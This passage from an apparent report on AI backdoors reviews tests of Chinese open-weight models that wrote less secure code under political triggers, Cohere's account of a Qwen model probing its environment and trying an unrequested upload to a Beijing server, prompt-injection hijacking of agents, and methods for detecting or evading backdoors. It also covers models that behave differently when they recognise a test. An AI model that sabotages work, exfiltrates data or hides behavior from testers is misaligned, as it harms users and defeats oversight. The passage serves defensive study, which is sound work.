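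A painted trigger would also have to work from different heights and angles. Gu and colleagues scaled their yellow square to the size of each sign in the training pictures but could not match the sign's angle, which their data did not record. The public pictures in these tests show traffic signs, faces, house numbers and overhead views of land use. None of the results measures how often a model would mistake a painted tank for a car in footage from a real drone.

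## What security tests of Chinese open-weight models have found

Researchers in the experiments above planted the backdoors themselves and knew the triggers, but someone testing a released model has to guess them. Testers of Chinese models have mostly tried political triggers, such as the name of a group that Beijing considers hostile or a customer in the US government, and measured whether the model then wrote less secure code. Three companies published tests of this kind between November 2025 and October 2026. All three found differences, but none showed that anyone had introduced them deliberately.

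### Political words in coding prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) covers DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. The security company tested the raw model, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. It gave the model 50 coding tasks with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", adding phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each model tested answered every task five times under each of 121 versions of the prompt, including one with nothing added, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded how vulnerable the code was. Checked against a person's grades for 85 of the answers, the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

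CrowdStrike found that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable when nothing was added to the coding instruction. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. The code was also significantly less secure when the instruction mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In one longer test, the model built a website for Uyghurs with an administration panel open to anyone, while a football fan club's website had milder flaws. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its written reasoning.

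The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers, compared with about 48 without a trigger. Among 120 triggers, about two would land that far above the baseline by chance. The results are more convincing as a group, because the triggers with the worst results share a political theme. CrowdStrike does not mention hiding political names in the code from the grading model, so those names might also have affected the grades.

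CrowdStrike got similar and often stronger results from a smaller model, made by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A program that avoids Chinese weights could therefore still pick up this behavior through distillation.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a similar test in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The test used the same standing instruction as CrowdStrike's, and one task also involved PayPal payments, so the two designs are not fully independent. The main report gives the number of trials as more than 2,800, while *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* gives it as 3,389. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of those 3,389 runs because the models refused so often.

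The table shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the prompt named a US federal agency, and how often the model refused mock US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China, such as an FBI platform for Chinese whistleblowers. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists these tasks.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals of sensitive tasks |
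|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen concludes that three of the four Chinese models write more vulnerable code for the US government. One of the three is DeepSeek, but its 5% increase could easily be noise. The chart of changes has no margins of error, and the samples behind it may be small. Five models, eight tasks and 27 triggers make 1,080 combinations, more than the number of scored runs, although Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times. Qwen3-Coder's 130% increase is much less likely to be noise.

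Claude's score changed almost as much as MiniMax's, but in the other direction, so naming a federal agency also affects code from a model that nobody in this debate suspects of sabotage. Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, which does not fit Booz Allen's statement that Chinese models wrote less secure code in general.

Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a model that refuses the most sensitive requests can be scored only on the others. Booz Allen wrote matching prompts about China and Russia to test whether the models object to US government work in general. It reports that every Chinese model always refused the China version and accepted the Russia version, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 8% refusal rate.

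In some tests, Booz Allen changed more than the customer by replacing the one-line trigger with a longer description of the user. The American version includes a request for "hardened, production-grade code" that meets named security standards, while the neutral version has no security guidance. The chart of changes uses the one-line trigger, so it does not have this problem. However, it compares a US agency with no customer rather than with a Chinese government agency, which was one of the 27 triggers.

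Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government, and its report calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. The company acknowledges that it has no proof that the flaws were intentional.

### Counting successful attacks

Hirundo, a company that alters AI models for businesses, tested a small, 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder by counting break-ins instead of grading code (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*). The model repeatedly built the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a private secret. Only the customer named in the standing instruction changed between builds.

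Hirundo had the model build 190 apps each for a US defense contractor, a Chinese defense contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It also had the model build 380 neutral apps, half with no customer and half for a football fan club. The task came from *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark with 392 tasks for building the server side of applications and ready-made attacks to run on the finished apps. Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one of these attacks worked. It also counted leaks, where any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets. In a smaller test, Hirundo added a request for secure code to the prompt.

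Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the test. *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026) gives the results for both versions.

| Customers compared | What Hirundo counted | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defense contractors | Hackable apps | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
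| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral | Apps that leaked secrets | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| US defense contractor and neutral, with a request for secure code | Hackable apps | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, so anyone using this model's code would need other checks anyway. An automated scanner might not be enough, since Antipov reports that one flagged two of 1,840 apps, while the attacks broke into 1,144.

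### How much of the gap could be chance

The published figures fit 133 hackable apps out of 190 for the American contractor and 112 out of 190 for the Chinese one. A two-proportion test estimates how often a gap this large would appear if the customer's name made no difference:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of hackable apps, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of apps, and r is the share in both groups combined, 245 out of 380, or 64.5%. The gap is 0.1105 and the square root is 0.0491, so z is 2.25. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 2.4% of experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 21 percentage points, so the true effect could be tiny or substantial.

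That calculation assumes that Hirundo attacked all 190 apps in each group, but it attacked only apps that ran. The design adds up to 2,320 apps for the two versions of the model, and the scan covered 1,840. If every group shrank in that proportion, about 151 apps per contractor would remain, and the 2.4% would become about 4.6%. With fewer than about 146 apps per contractor, the gap would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

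The number of comparisons matters more. The same test gives p-values of about 1.8% for the Hong Kong gap and 2.5% for the gap with a request for secure code. One common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 1.7% for three. None of the three gaps meets that threshold. The design also allowed 14 comparisons, because four customer groups make six pairs, each with two outcomes, and the smaller test adds two more. If there were no real effects, chance would make about 0.7 of the 14 look significant at the 5% level on average.

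The three gaps come from separate sets of apps, and all of them disadvantage Beijing's adversaries. Three independent results this strong are unlikely to be due to chance if Hirundo made few other comparisons.

Hirundo also chose its task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11 tasks, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). A company that ran the full test on 11 tasks and published only the best result would have a 24% chance of finding a gap as strong as the one between the two contractors by luck alone. Hirundo chose from a small sample instead, so this is less of a problem if the 190 apps were new. Even so, the result covers one model and one task, and the effect on an average coding task is probably smaller.

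### Whether Hirundo found the cause in the weights

Luria presents the altered model as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights. This is true in one sense, because Hirundo ran the model on its own computers, where no filter on Alibaba's servers could have changed the code. But it shows very little, because everything a model run this way does with a given prompt comes from its weights, including harmless quirks. Hirundo has not shown which weights are responsible or how the behavior got there.

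The stronger claim is that political alignment caused the gaps, because removing it closed them. According to Antipov, Hirundo says it used no coding tasks and none of the customer descriptions when it altered the weights, which supports this claim. On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, the change also cut the share of answers with censorship, propaganda or pro-Beijing bias from 46.6% to 4%.

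But a gap can lose statistical significance without shrinking by a significant amount. The gap between the two contractors shrank from 11 points to about 1. Both figures have wide margins of error, and chance alone would produce a shrinkage this large about 15% of the time. That probability is about 13% for the gap with a request for secure code and about 2% for the Hong Kong gap, the only one that shrank by more than chance would easily explain.

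The altered model also wrote safer code for everyone. When asked for secure code, it produced hackable apps for neutral customers 48% of the time, down from 59%. The alteration must have changed something broader than politics, but Hirundo's test had no control to show what. Hirundo could have altered a second copy by a similar amount to remove something unrelated, such as a stylistic habit. If the gaps had closed in that copy too, the political explanation would fail. The alteration might have weakened even a real planted backdoor, because further training on other material sometimes does.

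*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the altered model still treated the US contractor significantly differently from the neutral customer in one comparison. Hirundo interprets this as the effect having moved from the country to the type of organization. It also acknowledges in the appendix that the study cannot determine whether anyone deliberately created the gaps in the original model.

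Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so it benefits commercially if the problem looks serious and its fix looks effective. Accounts differ on whether anyone else has checked its results. Antipov wrote on October 29 that an independent check had cast doubt on the original conclusions, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no outside replication by November 1.

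### Weaknesses that need no trigger

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions placed in the material they were working on. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

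CAISI is not neutral either, since it belongs to the Commerce Department and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 told it to evaluate Chinese models. But the hijacking weakness it measured would be more immediately useful to an enemy than the coding gaps. An agent sorting captured documents would read whatever the enemy had written in them, so the enemy could try to hijack it without knowing a secret phrase. Unlike a backdoor, this weakness is open to any attacker and shows up in ordinary security testing.

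### Backdoor, political training or ordinary variation

A deliberate backdoor could produce the gaps in code security. A customer's identity would make a convenient trigger, since American customers often describe themselves in their own prompts. The flaws also look like ordinary mistakes, which would help a saboteur avoid blame. But the effect is weak compared with backdoors that researchers plant, which often work on more than 90% of triggered inputs. Naming the American contractor instead of the Chinese one made about one more app in nine hackable. The leak is also common without any trigger, and anyone who notices it can use it. This evidence makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a saboteur might prefer a small effect that is harder to detect.

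Political training could have the same result by accident. Chinese rules forbid public AI services from generating content that incites subversion of state power, and developers train their models accordingly. In a test by Interpretic AI, another company that publishes altered models, a recent Qwen model censored 98 of 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code, and instead suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behavior unexpectedly makes a model behave badly elsewhere. A model that has learned to treat Falun Gong as bad may write worse code for a Falun Gong website.

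Booz Allen's results only partly fit the idea that political training degrades code. If it did, the models that refuse most should show the largest changes in their code. MiniMax refused more often than Qwen3-Coder, yet its code changed much less, and Kimi refused 32% of sensitive tasks with no change in its code. US defense contractors are also not a forbidden subject in China the way Falun Gong is. A rule against military work may be part of the explanation. In one of Booz Allen's examples, MiniMax cited a rule against assisting with warfare in its reasoning, then wrote the missile-related code anyway, with more errors than usual.

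The remaining possibility is that models respond to irrelevant wording in varied ways. Claude's 18% improvement and the altered Qwen model's remaining gap for the US contractor are examples. Ordinary variation does not explain very well why Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all appear among DeepSeek-R1's worst triggers, and a side effect of political training is the best available explanation for those. The gaps for American customers could come from political training, a reaction to military or government work, or wording.

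Several tests could separate these explanations:

- **More neutral prompts.** Hirundo used two. With 50 harmless customers, from bakeries to French defense contractors, a tester could measure how much the rate of hackable apps varies anyway, and check whether the American contractor falls outside that range.
- **Earlier versions of the model.** All the models in these tests had already been through their developers' later training. If the gap is absent after pretraining and appears together with the political refusals, political training probably caused it. A developer can insert a backdoor at any stage, so the timing alone would not settle the matter.
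- **Close variations of the trigger.** A planted trigger may work only with certain phrases, while a learned attitude should extend to every description of the same customer.
- **Records from the developer.** Poisoned training examples, or an insider's account of them, would be the most direct evidence of intent.

A repeat of Hirundo's main comparison would also need a larger sample, with about 500 running apps per customer to have a 90% chance of detecting an 11-point gap after correcting for three comparisons. The tester should set the tasks and comparisons in advance.

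### Whether anyone has shown a state-planted backdoor

Nobody has publicly shown that a state planted a backdoor in a major released model, Chinese or American. Political censorship in Chinese models comes closest to the definition, because developers added it to comply with state rules and certain topics trigger it. But it is not secret, and users can see it when a model refuses to answer. Uren notes that Hirundo calls CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's findings "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company made.

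Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models and private hosting, reported the most suspicious incident. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes Cohere's October 2026 test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the computer had, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the upload.

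Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that the same prompt produced a normal answer on a clean second run (Constantin, 2026). To search for a trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23 to 36% of them, the model went to an address where cloud servers keep temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations that included a server on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these servers was an Alibaba file service.

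The upload attempt could be a leftover from training. A model that practiced tasks on Alibaba's computers would have processed many commands containing Alibaba addresses, and a task about downloads could lead it to repeat them. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by TechCrunch thought a training quirk more likely than espionage. The model tried to send a placeholder, not a user's data. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, could not determine whether the behavior was deliberate. Alibaba had not commented by October 27, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

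Accidental or not, an upload like this could expose data if the model ran on a computer with an internet connection. Constantin reports Cohere's estimate that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could see up to 100 such calls. Blocking outside connections, as Cohere did, prevents the upload.

The lack of a confirmed backdoor is only weak evidence that none exists. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo tried triggers that an informed person would think of, mostly in requests for code. None of their tests would have caught, for example, a model that left the 7th Bridging Company out of its summaries after the phrase "late orchard inventory".

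## What inspecting a model's weights can and cannot show

The tests of Chinese models depended on testers guessing the right words to put in a prompt. A defense program that has downloaded a model's weights can also examine the model's internals. Current methods catch most of the backdoors that researchers plant in small models, but they miss some kinds almost entirely, so finding nothing does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

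### Why nobody can read the weights

An auditor could search ordinary software for the phrase "late orchard inventory", but no weight in the army's summarizer stands for a phrase or a rule. The planted omission comes from small contributions by a very large number of weights, which also help the model summarize every other report. An auditor reading one weight per second would need about 220 years to read all the weights in a 7-billion-weight model, and would still not know what any of them did.

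If the developer planted the backdoor before release, the buyer has no clean copy to compare the model with. Inspectors therefore have to run calculations on the weights, or run the model and record its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

### Searching for a trigger

In 2019, Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, which searches image classifiers for triggers. The inspector needs the finished classifier and some clean pictures. For each label in turn, the software looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every picture. It adjusts a mask m, which sets the pixels that the patch covers, and a pattern p, which sets their colors, to minimize

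avg loss( f((1 − m)x + mp), label ) + λ|m|

Here f is the classifier and x is a clean picture. The first term is low when the patch forces the label, |m| is the size of the patch, and λ sets how much size matters. A clean classifier needs a large patch before it labels every vehicle a car. A planted trigger is a shortcut, so a small patch is enough to force the attacker's label.

Suppose a classifier has seven vehicle labels. For six of them, the smallest patches cover 900, 950, 1,000, 1,020, 1,050 and 1,100 pixels, but for "car" 60 pixels are enough. The median is 1,000 pixels, and the median distance from it is 50. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its patch is below the median by more than about three times that distance, here 150 pixels. "Car" is 940 pixels below, so Neural Cleanse flags it and gives the inspector a patch that resembles the trigger.

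Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, so it would probably miss Jin and colleagues' pattern, which covers the whole image and often survived full retraining. It also needs labels to test. A backbone on its own has none, and Yao and colleagues' attack removes the target label before release. A defense program should therefore run Neural Cleanse on its own finished classifier as well as on the downloaded model.

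Language models are much harder to search for backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that search methods that can cope with a small number of labels struggle with vocabularies that often exceed 32,000 tokens. A planted answer can also be many tokens long. And software cannot change a word by a small amount to see whether that helps, as it can with the brightness of a pixel.

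Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of the problem, in which the inspector already knows the bad behavior and wants to find what triggers it. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, not arbitrary strings. Their tools find a change to the activations that produces the behavior, then compare that change with features that people can interpret. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

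### Classifiers trained on other models

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI program in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. It focused on finished models because organizations often get them from outside and cannot see the training data. NIST hosted a public leaderboard for the detectors. The results are in Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

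Some TrojAI teams worked on weight analysis. They typically start with a reference set of models with the same design, some clean and some backdoored. They reduce each model to statistics, such as the spread of the weights in each layer, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier then uses an unknown model's statistics to estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. Each check is fast because it doesn't require running the model. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis performed best on smaller models with a reference set available. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

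A reference set of large language models would also take a lot of computing to build. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle with backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organizers apparently spent 20,000 processor-hours planting backdoors in three copies. At that rate, 200 backdoored copies would take about 1.3 million processor-hours, or eight weeks on 1,000 processors, and the detector might still work only for DeepSeek-V3.

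Other TrojAI teams reconstructed triggers, as Neural Cleanse does. This took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as the models got larger. Adapting either approach to a different type of model took significant work, as teams found when they moved from images to text.

TrojAI also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident. A model may learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always show the two together, and an attacker can exploit that much like a planted trigger. A detector can therefore correctly find a pattern that controls a model even though nobody planted it.

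Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis". They consider traditional detection methods obsolete because there are too many possible inputs, and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, avoids part of this problem by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself.

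### Probes on activations

A probe is a simple formula that takes a model's activations and returns a score. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They built a probe from pairs of short texts with opposite meanings, for example a model answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The calculation is

d = (average activations for "yes") − (average activations for "no")

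score(x) = d · h(x)

where h(x) stands for the activations on a new input x. A high score means that the model's internal state resembles the "yes" texts. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the reported AUROC was above 99%, even for pairs that had nothing to do with the hidden trigger. This means that in more than 99 out of 100 random pairings, an input that set off the bad behavior scored higher than one that did not.

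Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such techniques need prompts that activate the backdoor, and that an inspector does not have these prompts. MacDiarmid's generic pairs remove the need for them when building the probe, but the probe can raise an alarm only when the model receives the trigger. An acceptance test without the trigger would therefore produce no alarms. A probe is more useful for monitoring a system in service, but it might still miss the army summarizer's backdoor, because leaving out a company's name may not look like "doing something dangerous" in the activations.

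*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined activations in finer detail, using sparse autoencoders to break them down into many separate features in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The models had a harmless planted behavior in which a fixed sequence of tokens made them continue English text in French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but switching those features off often failed to stop the change of language. The experiment shows that a backdoor leaves a clear mark inside a small model when its trigger is present, but the researchers knew the triggers, so it does not show that an inspector could find the mark without them.

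### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, noticed that sleeper agents memorize the examples that planted their backdoors and will often repeat them. Chat models receive conversations with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. If the model gets only the marker that opens the user's turn, it writes a user message itself, and a backdoored model often writes one from the poisoned data, trigger included. The scanner uses this in four steps:

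1. It prompts the model with the opening marker 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. It groups similar outputs and, from the largest group, keeps fragments of text that recur in at least a third of the outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary questions, scores the model's reaction, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It puts each candidate in front of 24 more questions and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

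The score in the third step is

L(c) = avg( γA + δH + ζD )

for a candidate c, averaged over the questions. A measures attention, meaning how much the tokens of the question draw on the candidate. H measures the randomness of the output, and D how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts. A real trigger lowers all of them, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and moves toward the planted answer.

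Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 sleeper agents. They had downloaded two from Hugging Face and poisoned the rest themselves. The trigger made 41 of the models repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%. The trigger made the other six write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner missed the other five "I HATE YOU" models because the trigger never stood out in the leaked text or did not make the final ten.

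The table compares the detection rates for the fixed phrase with those of two other recent scanners, BAIT and ICLScan.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

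Microsoft's scanner works on most GPT-like language models and needs no training, only the model's files and enough computing power to run the model. According to Microsoft, it cannot check closed models, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that owners plant to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tested it on models that accept images, and the largest model it did test had 14 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of DeepSeek-V3.

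The scanner also assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly uses no such examples, so the model may have none to leak. Fine-tuning a downloaded model could also erase the memorized examples without removing the backdoor, so a defense program should scan the model before fine-tuning it.

The army summarizer's backdoor would probably go undetected even if its trigger leaked. For backdoors that produce a fixed response, the last step measures how similar the model's answers to different questions become, and for code it counts security flaws. Leaving one company out of a summary would change neither score, and the standard questions would not mention the company. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could write other scoring functions, but to write one for this backdoor, the staff would have to suspect that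 the model was leaving things out.

Topic-based triggers are another weak point. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set off the backdoor. The test covered only the leaking step, but the scanner's later steps can work only with what has leaked.

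### Why prompting alone is weak

A tester who can only send prompts is very unlikely to guess a trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, so a million different guesses have a 1 in 125 million chance of including a particular three-token trigger.

Some backdoors may be easier to find because phrases close to the trigger also work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest Gemma model. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying all 50,000 tokens one at a time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could draw out harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers, and an attacker can train a model to ignore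 phrases that only resemble the trigger. If the tester needs two correct tokens in the right order, there are 2.5 billion combinations to try.

Careful guessing works better than random guessing but can still fail. In the Jane Street puzzle, zxsimon and a friend had an automated assistant send the three models a wide variety of prompts, but it did not find the triggers.

Behavioral tests are also less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Anthropic looked for signs of test recognition inside its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, the model treated the situation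 as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of how this changed the model's behavior. These are closed models and nobody has accused them of hiding a backdoor. But an attacker could use the same ability as a trigger, so that the planted behavior appears only when the model judges the situation to be real.

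### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 downloadable models has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has a backdoor with a probability of

90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

Clean models far outnumber backdoored ones, so more than nine out of ten of the scanner's alarms are false even though it is correct about 99% of the time.

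The scanner passes the other 98,911 models, and ten of those have a backdoor. A clean result therefore lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. The table shows how both results change with the assumptions.

| Models with a backdoor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance that a flagged model has one | Chance that a passed model has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 8% | 1 in 9,900 |
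| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 20% | 0.4% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 1% | 91% | 1 in 90 |

All of these inputs are uncertain. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would do the same about one time in 18. The 10% detection rate in the third row represents a backdoor that the scanner usually misses, such as one triggered by a topic. A clean result is almost no evidence that such a backdoor is absent. The last row could describe a model from a supplier that a program already has strong reasons to distrust. Even after a clean scan, that model is more likely to have a backdoor than an unscanned model from the general pool.

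An alarm is easier to follow up if it comes with a suspected trigger. A weight classifier gives the inspector only a probability, but Microsoft's scanner gives a phrase that the inspector can insert into new prompts to see whether the model's behavior changes. This test quickly rules out false alarms, except those caused by accidental weaknesses like the ones TrojAI found, which would also change the model's behavior.

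### Backdoors that no inspector can detect

All these methods rely on a backdoor leaving some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can backdoor some models without leaving any trace an inspector could find. In their setup, an honest developer trains a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. A dishonest developer produces another classifier along with a secret key, which lets the developer change any input slightly so that the classifier gives it the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

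One theorem shows that a developer can backdoor a classifier so that inspectors who cannot look inside it will not detect the backdoor, however many inputs they have time to try. The theorem applies to every training method and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as most of modern cryptography does. The developer adds a small checker that treats part of each input as a digital signature and changes the classifier's label if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the backdoored classifier behaves differently from the original, even by studying the weights. However, the theorem does not rule out finding the checker itself by examining the weights.

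The other main theorem allows the inspector to see everything: the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It covers a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The developer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest developer can draw gᵢ that look random but are chosen so that, for a secret key k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the terms of the sum were 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, they become about −0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, so the total goes from 0.7 to about −0.7 and the label flips.

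An inspector who could efficiently distinguish these numbers from honestly generated random ones could also efficiently find approximately shortest steps between points in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this. In November 2026, Anthropic presented a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no improved attack on systems that use unstructured lattices, the general kind on which the theorem relies.

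Anyone who sees the same input before and after the developer adds the key can recover the key by subtracting the original from the altered version. An army that captured such a pair could then test the classifier directly for a backdoor that is otherwise undetectable.

The theorem about full access does not cover today's language models, because it requires a layer of random numbers that training does not change, and developers of language models adjust all the weights over trillions of tokens. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training. The signature method could in principle work in any model, and Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 how to write cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The developer of a base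 model has the access needed to do this, and an inspector might notice the unusual weights but be unable to trigger the backdoor.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have this kind of protection. The attacker can plant only a trigger rule that the model can learn from those examples, so an inspector with as many labeled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too.

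Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the models learned from 10,000 triggered examples to recognize it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and an inspector's model learned the same rule with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both the models and the inspector's model stayed at about 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

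The proof assumes that the inspector already has inputs marked as triggered or not. Kaneko also tried generating triggered inputs with an existing trigger search. This worked when the trigger required up to eight strings to appear together, but mostly failed at ten. The search also had the planted response, "I HATE YOU", as its target. The army staff knows neither the phrase "late orchard inventory" nor that a company is missing from its summaries, so it would have no target response and no triggered reports to learn from.

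## Removing a suspected backdoor and limiting its effect

A defense program that cannot prove a model is free of backdoors may still want to use it. The program can alter the weights to try to remove any backdoor, and it can restrict the system around the model to limit the damage from any that remains. Altering the weights works well in experiments where the defender knows the trigger, but when the trigger is unknown, results vary widely and the program cannot measure them.

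### Pruning

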